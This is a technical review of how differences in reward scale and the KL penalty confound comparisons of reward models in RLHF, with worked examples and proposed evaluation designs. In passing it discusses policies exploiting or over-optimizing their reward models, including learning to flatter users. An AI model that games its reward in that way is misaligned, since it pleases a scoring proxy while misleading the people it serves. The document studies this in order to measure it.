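| Conclusion | Better reward models improve the policy only slightly | A larger reward model helps modestly with reasoning | Regularization gives a better and less wordy policy | Accuracy is necessary but not sufficient; ancestry matters | Benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality |

The missing KL figures matter most, because a policy that hardly moved under too strict a penalty can get the same final score as one that moved a long way in a useless direction. Readers could tell the two apart if they knew the divergence. Without repeated runs, it is also hard to know which differences are larger than chance. Razin and colleagues are an exception on both normalization and seeds, since they standardized every reward function and trained three policies on each.

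The researchers knew that reward models' scores differ in range. A footnote in *RewardBench 2* warns that rewards are not meaningfully comparable across reward models, and the paper converts them to ranks before testing whether reward models favour text from their own base model. PPO, however, trains on the scores themselves rather than ranks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes that output ranges can be very different. It describes its PPO experiments as "quite robust to such variation" but gives no numbers to support this. Its recipe also assigns a fixed score of −10 to any answer that runs past the length limit, and the severity of that penalty depends on the range of the other scores.

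### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

Benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N sampling much better than it predicts reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance when each model picks the best of 16 answers. The table groups the 17 reward models used for reinforcement learning with PPO, all of which the paper's team trained. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the same nine tasks.

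| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine matched with the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Five mismatched | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |
| Three matched, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

In the paper's results, benchmark accuracy could identify a terrible reward model but not the best of several decent ones. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO performance, calculated from the individual results, is 0.72 for all 17 models and −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. Most of that reversal comes from the mismatched models, which had high benchmark scores but trained poor policies. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is about −0.26, but their policies are so similar that it means little.

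*Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of 0.37 with PPO results and 0.26 with best-of-16 results, and concludes that its accuracy scores faithfully predict how a reward model will steer a policy. The correlations are higher than those for two rival benchmarks, but with only six reward models, neither is distinguishable from zero. The paper defends its rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand questions per subject. Those intervals show how precise the accuracy scores are, not whether accuracy would predict policy quality in another set of reward models. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2-1.8B, answered only 48.5% of questions about art correctly, yet the policy trained with it was the second best overall.

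*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did, and linked this to steadier KL divergence during training. Differences in reward scale could produce the same pattern. If the most accurate reward models had also trained the longest, their score gaps would probably be wider, and the same KL coefficient β would restrain their policies less. But an accurate reward model could also make training unstable for reasons unrelated to scale, so a difference in KL divergence doesn't show that scale was the cause.

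### Mismatched reward models in *RewardBench 2*

The paper recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than simply downloading the model, on the grounds that a reward model works best when it is trained from the same starting model as the policy. In one well-controlled comparison, three reward models were trained on the same preference data for one epoch at the same learning rate. The two built on the policy's own starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, led to averages of 59.5 and 60.3. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led to an average of 56.4, although it had the highest benchmark score of the three.

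A different base model could also give the scores a different spread. If the Llama-based reward models had narrow spreads, the penalty at β = 0.05 would have been stronger relative to their scores and kept their policies close to the start. Their averages of 54.5 to 56.4, barely above the initial 54.1, would fit that explanation. The rerun at β = 0.0325 is evidence against it. Lowering β that far has the same effect, relative to the penalty, as multiplying the scores by 1.54, and the gap between matched and mismatched models remained. But that change is too small to rule out a spread three or four times too narrow.

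A spread that was too wide would cause the opposite problem, a policy that exploits the reward model and gets worse. That is less likely to explain the result, because the paper reports the best intermediate checkpoint of each run. A policy that improved and then declined would be scored at its peak, unless the peak fell between checkpoints.

The nine matched models provide indirect evidence that moderate differences in spread did little harm. Their developers trained them at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and for one to three epochs, which would normally produce score gaps of different widths, yet all nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. Either the spreads were similar anyway, or the differences mattered little in this PPO set-up, partly because of the choice of checkpoint. Ancestry therefore looks like a stronger explanation than scale, but the final KL of each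 run and the within-prompt spread of each reward model would be a much better test.

### More preference data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*

Scale more plausibly contributed to the results of one comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The researchers trained reward models of two sizes on either UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs that included it. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a policy with PPO. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

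| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K, PPO | AlpacaEval 2, best of 16 | AlpacaEval 2, PPO | All tests, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

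The paper concludes that improving a reward model improves the policy surprisingly little. The policies' overall averages after PPO span only 1.2 points, although the reward models' RewardBench scores span almost 19.

When the two 70-billion-parameter models only picked answers, they did equally well on GSM8K, and the UltraFeedback model was ahead on AlpacaEval 2. But after PPO, the mixture model's policy was 6.5 points behind on GSM8K and 4.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2. In the paper's own sweep of β, weakening the penalty likewise raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K scores, because the policy was fitting GPT-4's preferences more closely at the expense of other abilities.

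The mixture model's policy looks like one trained with a looser penalty. Both 70-billion-parameter models used β = 0.0325, but the mixture model's scores may have been more spread out because it had trained on four times as many pairs, also for one epoch. In that case, a larger β might have recovered some of the lost mathematics performance, and the comparison would understate the value of the extra data. The published sweep doesn't test this because it covers only the two UltraFeedback models.

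The 13-billion-parameter pair counts against this reading. Those two reward models differed in training data in the same way, but instead of a trade-off, the mixture model's policy was slightly behind on both tests. Noisy labels in the mixture could also have narrowed the gaps instead of widening them, and according to the paper, some of the added data may have been noisy. A simpler explanation is that the larger mixture model gave higher rewards to the kind of answer that GPT-4 favors, and that PPO exploited this more than a choice among 16 answers could. No published result separates these explanations, so the result justifies measuring the spreads but doesn't show that there was an error.

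### Shorter answers after regularization

Hong and colleagues applied one β to very different scores in their RLOO experiments. In the larger experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against two 8-billion-parameter reward models, a public one trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and another trained with the sum-to-zero penalty. Judging by the axes of the training plots, rewards ran somewhere between −11 and −5 under the plain model and between −1 and 1 under the regularized one.

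These ranges suggest a large difference in scale, although they show how far average rewards could have risen, not how much scores varied within a prompt. At β = 0.05, a gain of 6 points offsets the penalty on 120 nats of divergence and a gain of 2 points offsets only 40, so the penalty was probably stricter for the regularized model.

| Policy | Average answer length | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length |
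|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained on the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained on the regularized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The researchers emphasize that answers became 40% shorter while the win rate rose by 7%. The change in length is far too large to dismiss, but the 7% is a relative increase, and the win rates of the two trained policies differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

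A stricter penalty alone does not explain the shorter answers, because it would keep the policy closer to its starting point, where answers averaged 2,247. The policy with the stricter penalty instead moved much further from that length. Tightening the penalty on the plain model would presumably have given a length between 2,180 and 2,247, far above 1,337. The difference in scale may even have reduced the regularized model's effect, and an equal effective KL coefficient might have made the contrast larger.

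The offset is harder to rule out. It would matter if the training code gave unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, as Huang and colleagues did. Under the plain model, where typical scores ran from −11 to −5, an unfinished answer would have scored higher than almost any finished one, which would have encouraged long answers. Under the regularized model, −1 would have been near the bottom of the range, which would have encouraged short answers. The published settings list no such rule, so this is only a possibility, but it would be easy to check the code.

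The smaller experiment used reward models with 3 billion parameters and scored the policies with ArmoRM, again as a stand-in for human judgement. ArmoRM's scores kept rising for the policy trained on the regularized model but levelled off in the second half of training for the policy trained on the plain one. The quality of the reward model is a likelier cause than a wider spread of rewards in the plain model, which would have loosened the penalty. In the plots, the reward axes cover 2 points for the plain model and 1.75 for the regularized one, and the divergence axes end at 17.5 and 15 nats, so the two policies evidently moved about as far for about the same gain in their own rewards. This is the only experiment in the five studies with enough published detail for such a check.

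### Comparisons based on rankings alone

A comparison can avoid the problem by using only the order of the scores, as best-of-N sampling and ordinary benchmark accuracy do. One part of *RewardBench 2* uses the size of score gaps. The questions in this part have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the test is whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers. Both gaps come from the same reward model and the same prompt, so offset and scale cancel.

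Best-of-N results help interpret the PPO runs in *Personalized RewardBench*. These runs had no KL penalty, so differences in reward scale could affect the results only through other parts of the training, such as the value network. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the user's stated needs. Before PPO training, the policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.136.

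| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The order is almost the same in the last two columns, except that the 3B and 8B Skywork models change places. Best-of-16 selection ignores units, so the units probably didn't determine the PPO ranking, though they may have affected how badly the weaker runs failed. All six reward models improved on the untrained policy in best-of-16 selection, but two of the PPO-trained policies ended below it. Results also varied widely between subjects. The policy trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions. Collapses like that could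 come from a value network destabilized by large scores, from reward exploitation with no penalty to limit it, or from bad luck in a single run.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) kept reward scale out of policy training by using only each reward model's ranking of answers. The paper introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and tests it by training one policy for each of nine popular reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-scoring answer to each prompt became the "chosen" one, and the "rejected" one came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking. The draw was the same for every reward model.

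The researchers then trained the policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones without using a numerical reward. Doubling a reward model's scores, or adding a different offset on every prompt, would not have changed the training pairs. DPO has its own β, but it multiplies differences in log-probability, not reward scores, so it is equally strict for all nine.

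People on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, was rated 1216, the worst, trained with Nemotron-4-340B, 1172, and the untrained model 1178. Each rating had a margin of about 10. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, although the researchers had chosen them partly for their high RewardBench scores. Well-regarded reward models can fail to improve a policy even when the units of their scores don't affect the comparison.

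The new benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings, and plain accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. This correlation is much higher than the 0.37 in *Personalized RewardBench*, but removing the units may not be the reason. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the studies also differ in their reward models, policies, prompts and judges. DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy less opportunity to exploit its reward model, and the paper acknowledges that this limits how far its findings carry over to PPO.

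InternLM2-7B trained a better policy than InternLM2-20B under DPO, with ratings of 1204 and 1173, and also under PPO in *Personalized RewardBench*. So a difference in reward scale isn't needed to explain why the larger model did worse.

Hou and colleagues normalized the scores within each prompt before PPO, which removed the units but kept more information than the ranking alone. With four sampled answers per prompt, the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter reward model averaged 53.5 over five benchmarks, and the policy trained with the 9-billion-parameter one averaged 52.3. With 16 answers, the averages were 53.6 and 53.0. On AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model scored higher. Differences in units are unlikely to have caused any of these gaps.

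The normalization may instead have hidden part of the larger model's advantage. The larger reward model improved reasoning consistently only with more than two answers per prompt, which is also when the spacing between normalized scores starts to matter. But more answers also meant larger batches, which could also explain the improvement.

### Experiments that change only the units

None of these studies multiplied the scores of a set of reward models by different constants, retrained the policies and checked whether their order changed. The closest they came was repeating some runs with a different β. *RewardBench 2* changed β only slightly, and only for the mismatched models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested four values from 0.01 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a fivefold change in reward scale relative to the penalty. Its results show that a shared β can exaggerate or hide a difference between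 reward models, but it compared only two, which is too few to show how often a shared β would change a ranking.

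## Ways to compare reward models on equal terms

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that judging a learned reward by the policy it trains doesn't distinguish a reward that fails to reflect what people want from training that fails to optimize it properly. For example, when reward models share training settings, a KL coefficient far too large for the scale of one model's rewards makes that reward model look bad, even though the problem is in the training. Several ways of designing the comparison reduce this risk, but they require very different amounts of resources.

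### Matching the spread before training

The cheapest fix is to put all the scores in the same unit, using the starting policy's answers.

1. Draw several hundred training prompts and sample, say, eight answers to each from the starting policy.
2. Score the same answers with every reward model.
3. For each reward model, compute the variance of its eight scores on each prompt, average the variances over prompts, and take the square root. Call this σ_w.
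4. Compute the mean m of all the reward model's scores, and train on (r − m)/σ_w with both numbers frozen.
5. Set any fixed scores and reward limits in the new unit, and rescale a value network copied from the reward model.
6. Recompute σ_w on the policy's answers at several points during training.

In the example below, two reward models rank three answers to each of two prompts identically.

| | Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Overall standard deviation | σ_w |
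|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Reward model B | −6, −4, −2 | 4, 6, 8 | 5.76 | 2 |

Before any rescaling, neighbouring answers are 1 point apart under A and 2 points apart under B. Dividing by the overall standard deviation changes the gaps to 0.95 and 0.35, so A's gap goes from half of B's to 2.7 times B's. Dividing by the within-prompt standard deviation, σ_w, makes both gaps 1. Razin and colleagues divided by the overall standard deviation in their main runs and by the within-prompt one in a single rerun.

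With 500 prompts and eight answers to each, the typical error in σ_w is about 1% if scores are normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, and somewhat larger otherwise. This requires sampling 4,000 answers and scoring them once with each reward model.

According to Kim and colleagues, dividing by a standard deviation amounts to rescaling the temperature, which here is β. Multiplying β by σ_w instead of dividing the scores would therefore give an equivalent objective. Rescaling the scores is safer, because the value network's limits and any bounds on the reward are also in units of score.

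A reward model that gives a few rare answers very high scores can move the policy much further than another with the same σ_w. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, where a fraction p of the starting policy's answers pass. Without normalization, the divergence between the starting policy and the best policy is about p(1 − p)/(2β²). Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes it about 1/(2β²) at any pass rate, but this approximation requires β to be large compared with the scores. At β = 1, the best policy for standardized scores is 0.33 nats from the starting policy if half the answers pass, and about 4.6 nats if one in a hundred does.

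The spreads are also matched only at the start of the run. Liu and colleagues saw the standard deviation of rewards fall quickly on easy mathematics problems, and the spreads of two reward models' scores may narrow at different rates. Recomputing σ_w shows whether this happened. Updating the divisor during the run would keep the spreads equal, but it would also gradually change how strict the penalty is.

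Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a version of this design to compare an ordinary reward model with ones trained to resist manipulated text, such as answers with swapped words or irrelevant sentences. Before reinforcement learning, they scored the starting policy's answers to all training prompts with each reward model, then normalized that model's rewards by the overall mean and standard deviation of those scores.

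Dividing each reward model's scores by an overall divisor would normally leave their within-prompt spreads mismatched. But training used the REINFORCE++ variant with a baseline, which divides by a batch-wide value and so cancels any constant factor. If the KL penalty stayed in a separate loss, as it usually does in that algorithm, training in effect rematched the average within-prompt spread in every batch.

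An independent language model judged the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts. The table shows the average margin in its scores. "Robust" means the reward model with medium-strength training against manipulation.

| β | Plain policy over untrained | Robust policy over untrained | Robust policy over plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The policy trained on the plain reward model also diverged more per token, but doubling β reduced that policy's lead over the untrained model. This suggests that the policy had not yet peaked, and so that an earlier checkpoint would not have matched the robust policy. The robust reward model's advantage is therefore hard to explain by units or a badly chosen β. The significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between repeated training runs.

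### Tuning each reward model separately

A sweep allows researchers to compare reward models at the settings that suit each one. They train policies at several values of β and several learning rates, then compare the best result for each reward model. This also corrects for mismatches that σ_w does not capture, such as a skewed distribution of scores.

The sweep should cover the same range of β divided by reward spread for every reward model. If β runs from 0.01 to 0.1 for two models whose spreads differ fivefold, their effective KL coefficients overlap over only a twofold range. If a model does best at the edge of its range, its optimum may lie outside that range.

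Each reward model also has to get the same number of runs, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the true mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points. Retraining with the chosen setting using new seeds and evaluating the result on new prompts removes this bias.

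Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, designed their whole evaluation around sweeps. They wanted to know whether a reward model that ignores answer length trains better policies than an ordinary one. Longer answers tend to win with both reward models and judges, so they plotted every trained policy by its average length and its win score:

$$\text{win score}=50+100\times\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}.$$

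GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts, so a score of 50 means no improvement. For each reward model, the researchers drew the Pareto front, the line through the policies that no other policy beats on both length and score. A better reward model should have a higher front.

The PPO search covered three learning rates, four values of β, three limits on the probability ratio, three batch sizes and three reward-clipping settings, for a total of 324 combinations, though the runs at the smallest β were not finished. One run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so the full grid would take about 28,500 GPU-hours. A smaller sweep of five values of β, three learning rates and three seeds would take about 4,000 GPU-hours per reward model.

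At lengths of at least 210 tokens, the *ODIN* reward model had the higher front with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a value network. Its final layer has normalized weights and the ordinary model's does not, so their scores probably had different spreads. Testing β over an eightfold range makes that difference much less of a concern. The search also covered more settings for the ordinary reward model, including reward clipping and length penalties, so luck in picking the best runs should have favoured it. Eight students then compared answers from policies with similar answer lengths and preferred those from policies trained with *ODIN*, most clearly at the longest length, 260 tokens.

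Length is only one sign that a policy is exploiting its reward model, so *ODIN*'s plots against length would not distinguish a policy that improved from one that learned to flatter users in responses of the same length. Plotting against KL divergence is more general.

### Measuring how much tuning matters

A sweep also shows how far a shared setting would have misled the comparison. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for an algorithm's reliance on tuning across a set of tasks E:

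$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h).$$

Γ(e, h) is the score on task e with settings h, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of results on that task is 0 and the 95th is 1. The first term is the average score when each task uses its own best settings. The second is the average score when all tasks share the settings that give the highest average. If the same settings are best for every task, Φ is zero.

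The same formula works with reward models in place of tasks. In this invented example, an independent judge rates the policies from 0 to 1.

| β | Policy trained on A | Policy trained on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

With separate tuning, A reaches 0.60 and B reaches 0.68, an average of 0.64. The best shared setting, β = 0.10, averages 0.54, so Φ = 0.10. B's real lead is 0.08, but at β = 0.05 A seems slightly better, and at β = 0.10 B's lead seems to be 0.28. If matching the spreads brought Φ close to zero, the difference between A's and B's best β would have been mostly due to units. Adkins and colleagues also rescale scores separately for each task because tasks give rewards in different units. That step doesn't carry over here, because one judge's ratings already share a unit, and rescaling them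 for each reward model would erase the difference in quality.

Their experiments give reason not to assume that normalization removes the need to tune. They ran PPO and six variants on five simulated robot tasks, with 625 combinations of settings and 200 runs of each, for a total of over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of processor time. All three methods of normalizing advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, Φ. The score rose by more than the sensitivity with ordinary normalization by a minibatch's mean and standard deviation, but by less with the other two methods, which divide by a range of percentiles.

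This is compatible with the algebra. Normalization cancels a constant factor, but tasks differ by much more than that, and Φ rises whenever the best result on each task improves by more than the best shared compromise does. The experiments used small networks, with no learned reward models or KL penalty, so the size of the effect in RLHF is unknown, but a recipe that normalizes its scores still needs a sweep.

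### Comparing quality at equal KL

Researchers can also compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They save checkpoints throughout each run, measure each checkpoint's KL divergence, and plot an independent measure of quality against it. They can then compare two policies at, for example, 10 nats, even if the runs used different values of β, learning rates or score units.

The reward models' own scores cannot serve as the measure of quality. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of training, the average score rises roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They explain that a small change in the policy raises the score in proportion to the change, because the starting policy isn't yet optimized for that score. The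 divergence grows with the square of the change, because it starts at its minimum of zero. The increase in score is therefore proportional to √KL.

If a reward model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, eliminating β from the earlier formulas for the best policy's gain and divergence gives the slope of that line:

$$\text{gain in score}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

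Doubling every score doubles the slope of the curve without improving any answer. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation σ doesn't make the curves informative either, because every reward model with normally distributed scores then has the same ideal curve, however inaccurate its scores are.

An independent quality measure avoids this. If quality on a prompt has standard deviation σ_q and correlation ρ with the reward model's scores, and both are normally distributed, then

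$$\text{gain in quality}=\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The gain in quality depends on how well the reward model's scores track quality, not on their units. Suppose reward model A has σ = 1 and ρ = 0.6, and B has σ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. At 2 nats, A's score has risen by 2 points and B's by 4, but quality has risen by 1.2σ_q under A and only 1.0σ_q under B.

This holds only before over-optimization sets in. One reward model may be ahead at 5 nats while the other reaches a higher peak at 30, so the ranking can depend on the divergence at which they are compared. The whole curve shows both the early slope and how much optimization the reward model can withstand.

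It is hard to find a judge that is independent of the reward models being compared. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with both. The two models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. They caution that two models trained this way may share flaws. Human comparisons also showed less improvement than the reward models predicted. A judge trained on a different dataset is better, and human ratings of a few checkpoints can test it.

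Brown and colleagues give another reason to use an outside judge. Their two algorithms reached similar scores at similar divergences, but GPT-4o mini preferred one algorithm's answers at every β they tested. The margins are uncertain because they used only 32 prompts per task.

Researchers should sum a policy's divergence from its starting point over each whole answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer adds up to 10 nats and a 400-token answer to 20, so the per-token figure understates how far a policy that writes longer answers has moved. The prompts and sampling settings should also be the same for every policy.

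This design needs far less training than a full sweep if one long run per seed supplies all the checkpoints. Judging is the main burden, since eight checkpoints, three seeds and 500 prompts require 12,000 judgements per reward model. Policies with equal KL can still differ in other ways. One may reach 10 nats through better reasoning and another through formatting, and a badly chosen learning rate can still spoil a run.

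### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of a reward model's scores, so their units don't matter, and it requires no further policy training. The starting policy generates N answers to a prompt, and a judge rates the answer that each reward model scores highest.

All the reward models can choose from the same answers, which removes one source of noise. Once a judge has rated 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, testing another reward model only requires scoring those answers. If scores are normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises quality by about 1.77ρσ_q on average, where ρ is the correlation between reward and quality and σ_q is the standard deviation of quality. This test therefore estimates the same correlation as the early slope of the equal-KL curve.

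Best-of-N sampling gives much less information about how reward models behave at larger divergences from the starting policy. Bai and colleagues give the divergence from keeping the top k of N answers as log(N/k). This is 2.8 nats for the best of 16 and 6.9 for the best of 1,000. Reaching 20 nats would take almost 500 million answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence and produce answers the starting policy would almost never write, and a reward model's worst errors may be on those answers.

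Best-of-N selection also doesn't show whether a policy can learn from the reward. Its results don't reflect the size of the score gaps, the noise in the gradient or whether the reward model and policy descend from the same base model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, for example, two reward models were about equally good at picking mathematics answers, but the policies trained with them performed differently. The test is therefore best for screening. A reward model that picks badly among 16 ordinary answers is a poor candidate for an expensive training run, but one that picks well still needs to be tested in training.

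### Distances between reward functions

Researchers can also compare reward functions directly, without a policy or a judge. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is unaffected by two changes that leave the best unpenalized policy the same. The first is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. The second is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

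EPIC first removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters S and S′ stand for states and A for an action, all drawn independently at random. The method then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Two rewards can have a distance of zero without being identical, a property that *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as ideal for recognizing equivalent rewards.

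Scoring an answer with a single number can be treated as a one-step episode in which the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. Shaping then only adds an offset b(x) that depends on the prompt, and EPIC removes it by subtracting an average score for the prompt. But EPIC's formula draws the answers for that average independently of the prompt, so taken literally, it would require the reward model to score, for example, a pasta recipe as a reply to a question about tax. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the more general point that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

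Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a broader family of distances (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison). A STARC distance removes shaping with a function c, divides the result by its size n, and measures how far apart the two standardized rewards are:

$$d(R_1,R_2)=m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\;\frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right).$$

One of their choices for c subtracts the value of the current state under some fixed policy. If that is the starting policy and each answer gets one score, c subtracts the average score of the policy's answers to the prompt. If n is the root-mean-square size over those answers, n equals σ_w, and the standardization is the same as spread matching except that it also removes the prompt offsets.

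Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimizing one reward instead of the other, and show that EPIC gives neither under their definition of that loss. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound for EPIC with optimal policies, but it grows with K, the largest factor by which a trained policy can over-represent any answer relative to the sample used to compute the distance. For a policy 20 nats from its starting point, K is at least e²⁰, about 485 million, if the sample comes from the starting policy. A bound that loose is useless in practice, but it reflects a real danger, because two reward models can agree on nearly every answer in the sample and disagree completely about the unusual answers that training produces.

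Neither distance accounts for the KL penalty. If B's scores are twice A's, the distance between them is zero, yet they train different policies at the same β. The distance also doesn't show which reward model is better. Judging that requires a trusted reference, such as a reward model trained on far more human data. These distances are most useful for detecting when two reward models are nearly the same apart from their units.

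### As shipped or after calibration

One objection to rescaling is that the spread of the scores is part of a reward model's quality. A wide gap indicates confidence, and a policy should take more risks for a confident score than for a doubtful one. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted people's agreement very accurately from the size of the gap. Equalizing the spreads discards some of that information.

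Normalization methods differ in how much information about a reward model's confidence they remove. Dividing all of the model's scores by one constant removes only its average level of confidence. Score gaps are still wider for clear cases than for near-ties, and scores are still more spread out on prompts where people agree than on contentious ones. Dividing each prompt's scores by their own standard deviation also removes the differences in spread between prompts.

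The average level of confidence matters when the user will not tune β. A developer who plans to download a reward model and use it in a standard recipe should test each candidate in that recipe with its original scores. The best model may change with the recipe. A researcher who wants to know which preference data or training loss produces the better signal should compare the reward models after calibration, using a suitable scale for each.

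Calibration can remove a reward model's exaggerated confidence while keeping the confidence its accuracy justifies. For each reward model, the researcher finds the number T that makes σ(Δ/T) best fit the labels on a shared set of held-out human comparisons, where Δ is the score gap. If gaps of 2 predict 88% agreement but people agree only 73% of the time, T is about 2. Dividing the scores by T leaves more accurate reward models with wider spreads, as it should, so their policies move further under a shared β. Matching σ_w instead gives accurate and inaccurate reward models the same influence.

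Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers had high scores, and training pushes answers toward that range. Calibrating with a T fitted to ordinary answers may therefore make the scores look more trustworthy than they are late in a run. Separate sweeps don't rely on that fit, but they take much more compute.

### What to report

A comparison of reward models should report:

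- whether it tests them as shipped or after calibration;
- every step that shifts, divides or clips the scores, any fixed scores, and where the KL penalty enters;
- each reward model's within-prompt and between-prompt standard deviations, on the starting policy's answers and again on the final policy's;
- all the settings tried for each reward model, and how the researchers chose among them;
- quality against KL divergence per answer for every run, with the number of training seeds;
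- who or what judged quality, and any training data or base model it shares with the reward models;
- best-of-N results from the same starting policy.
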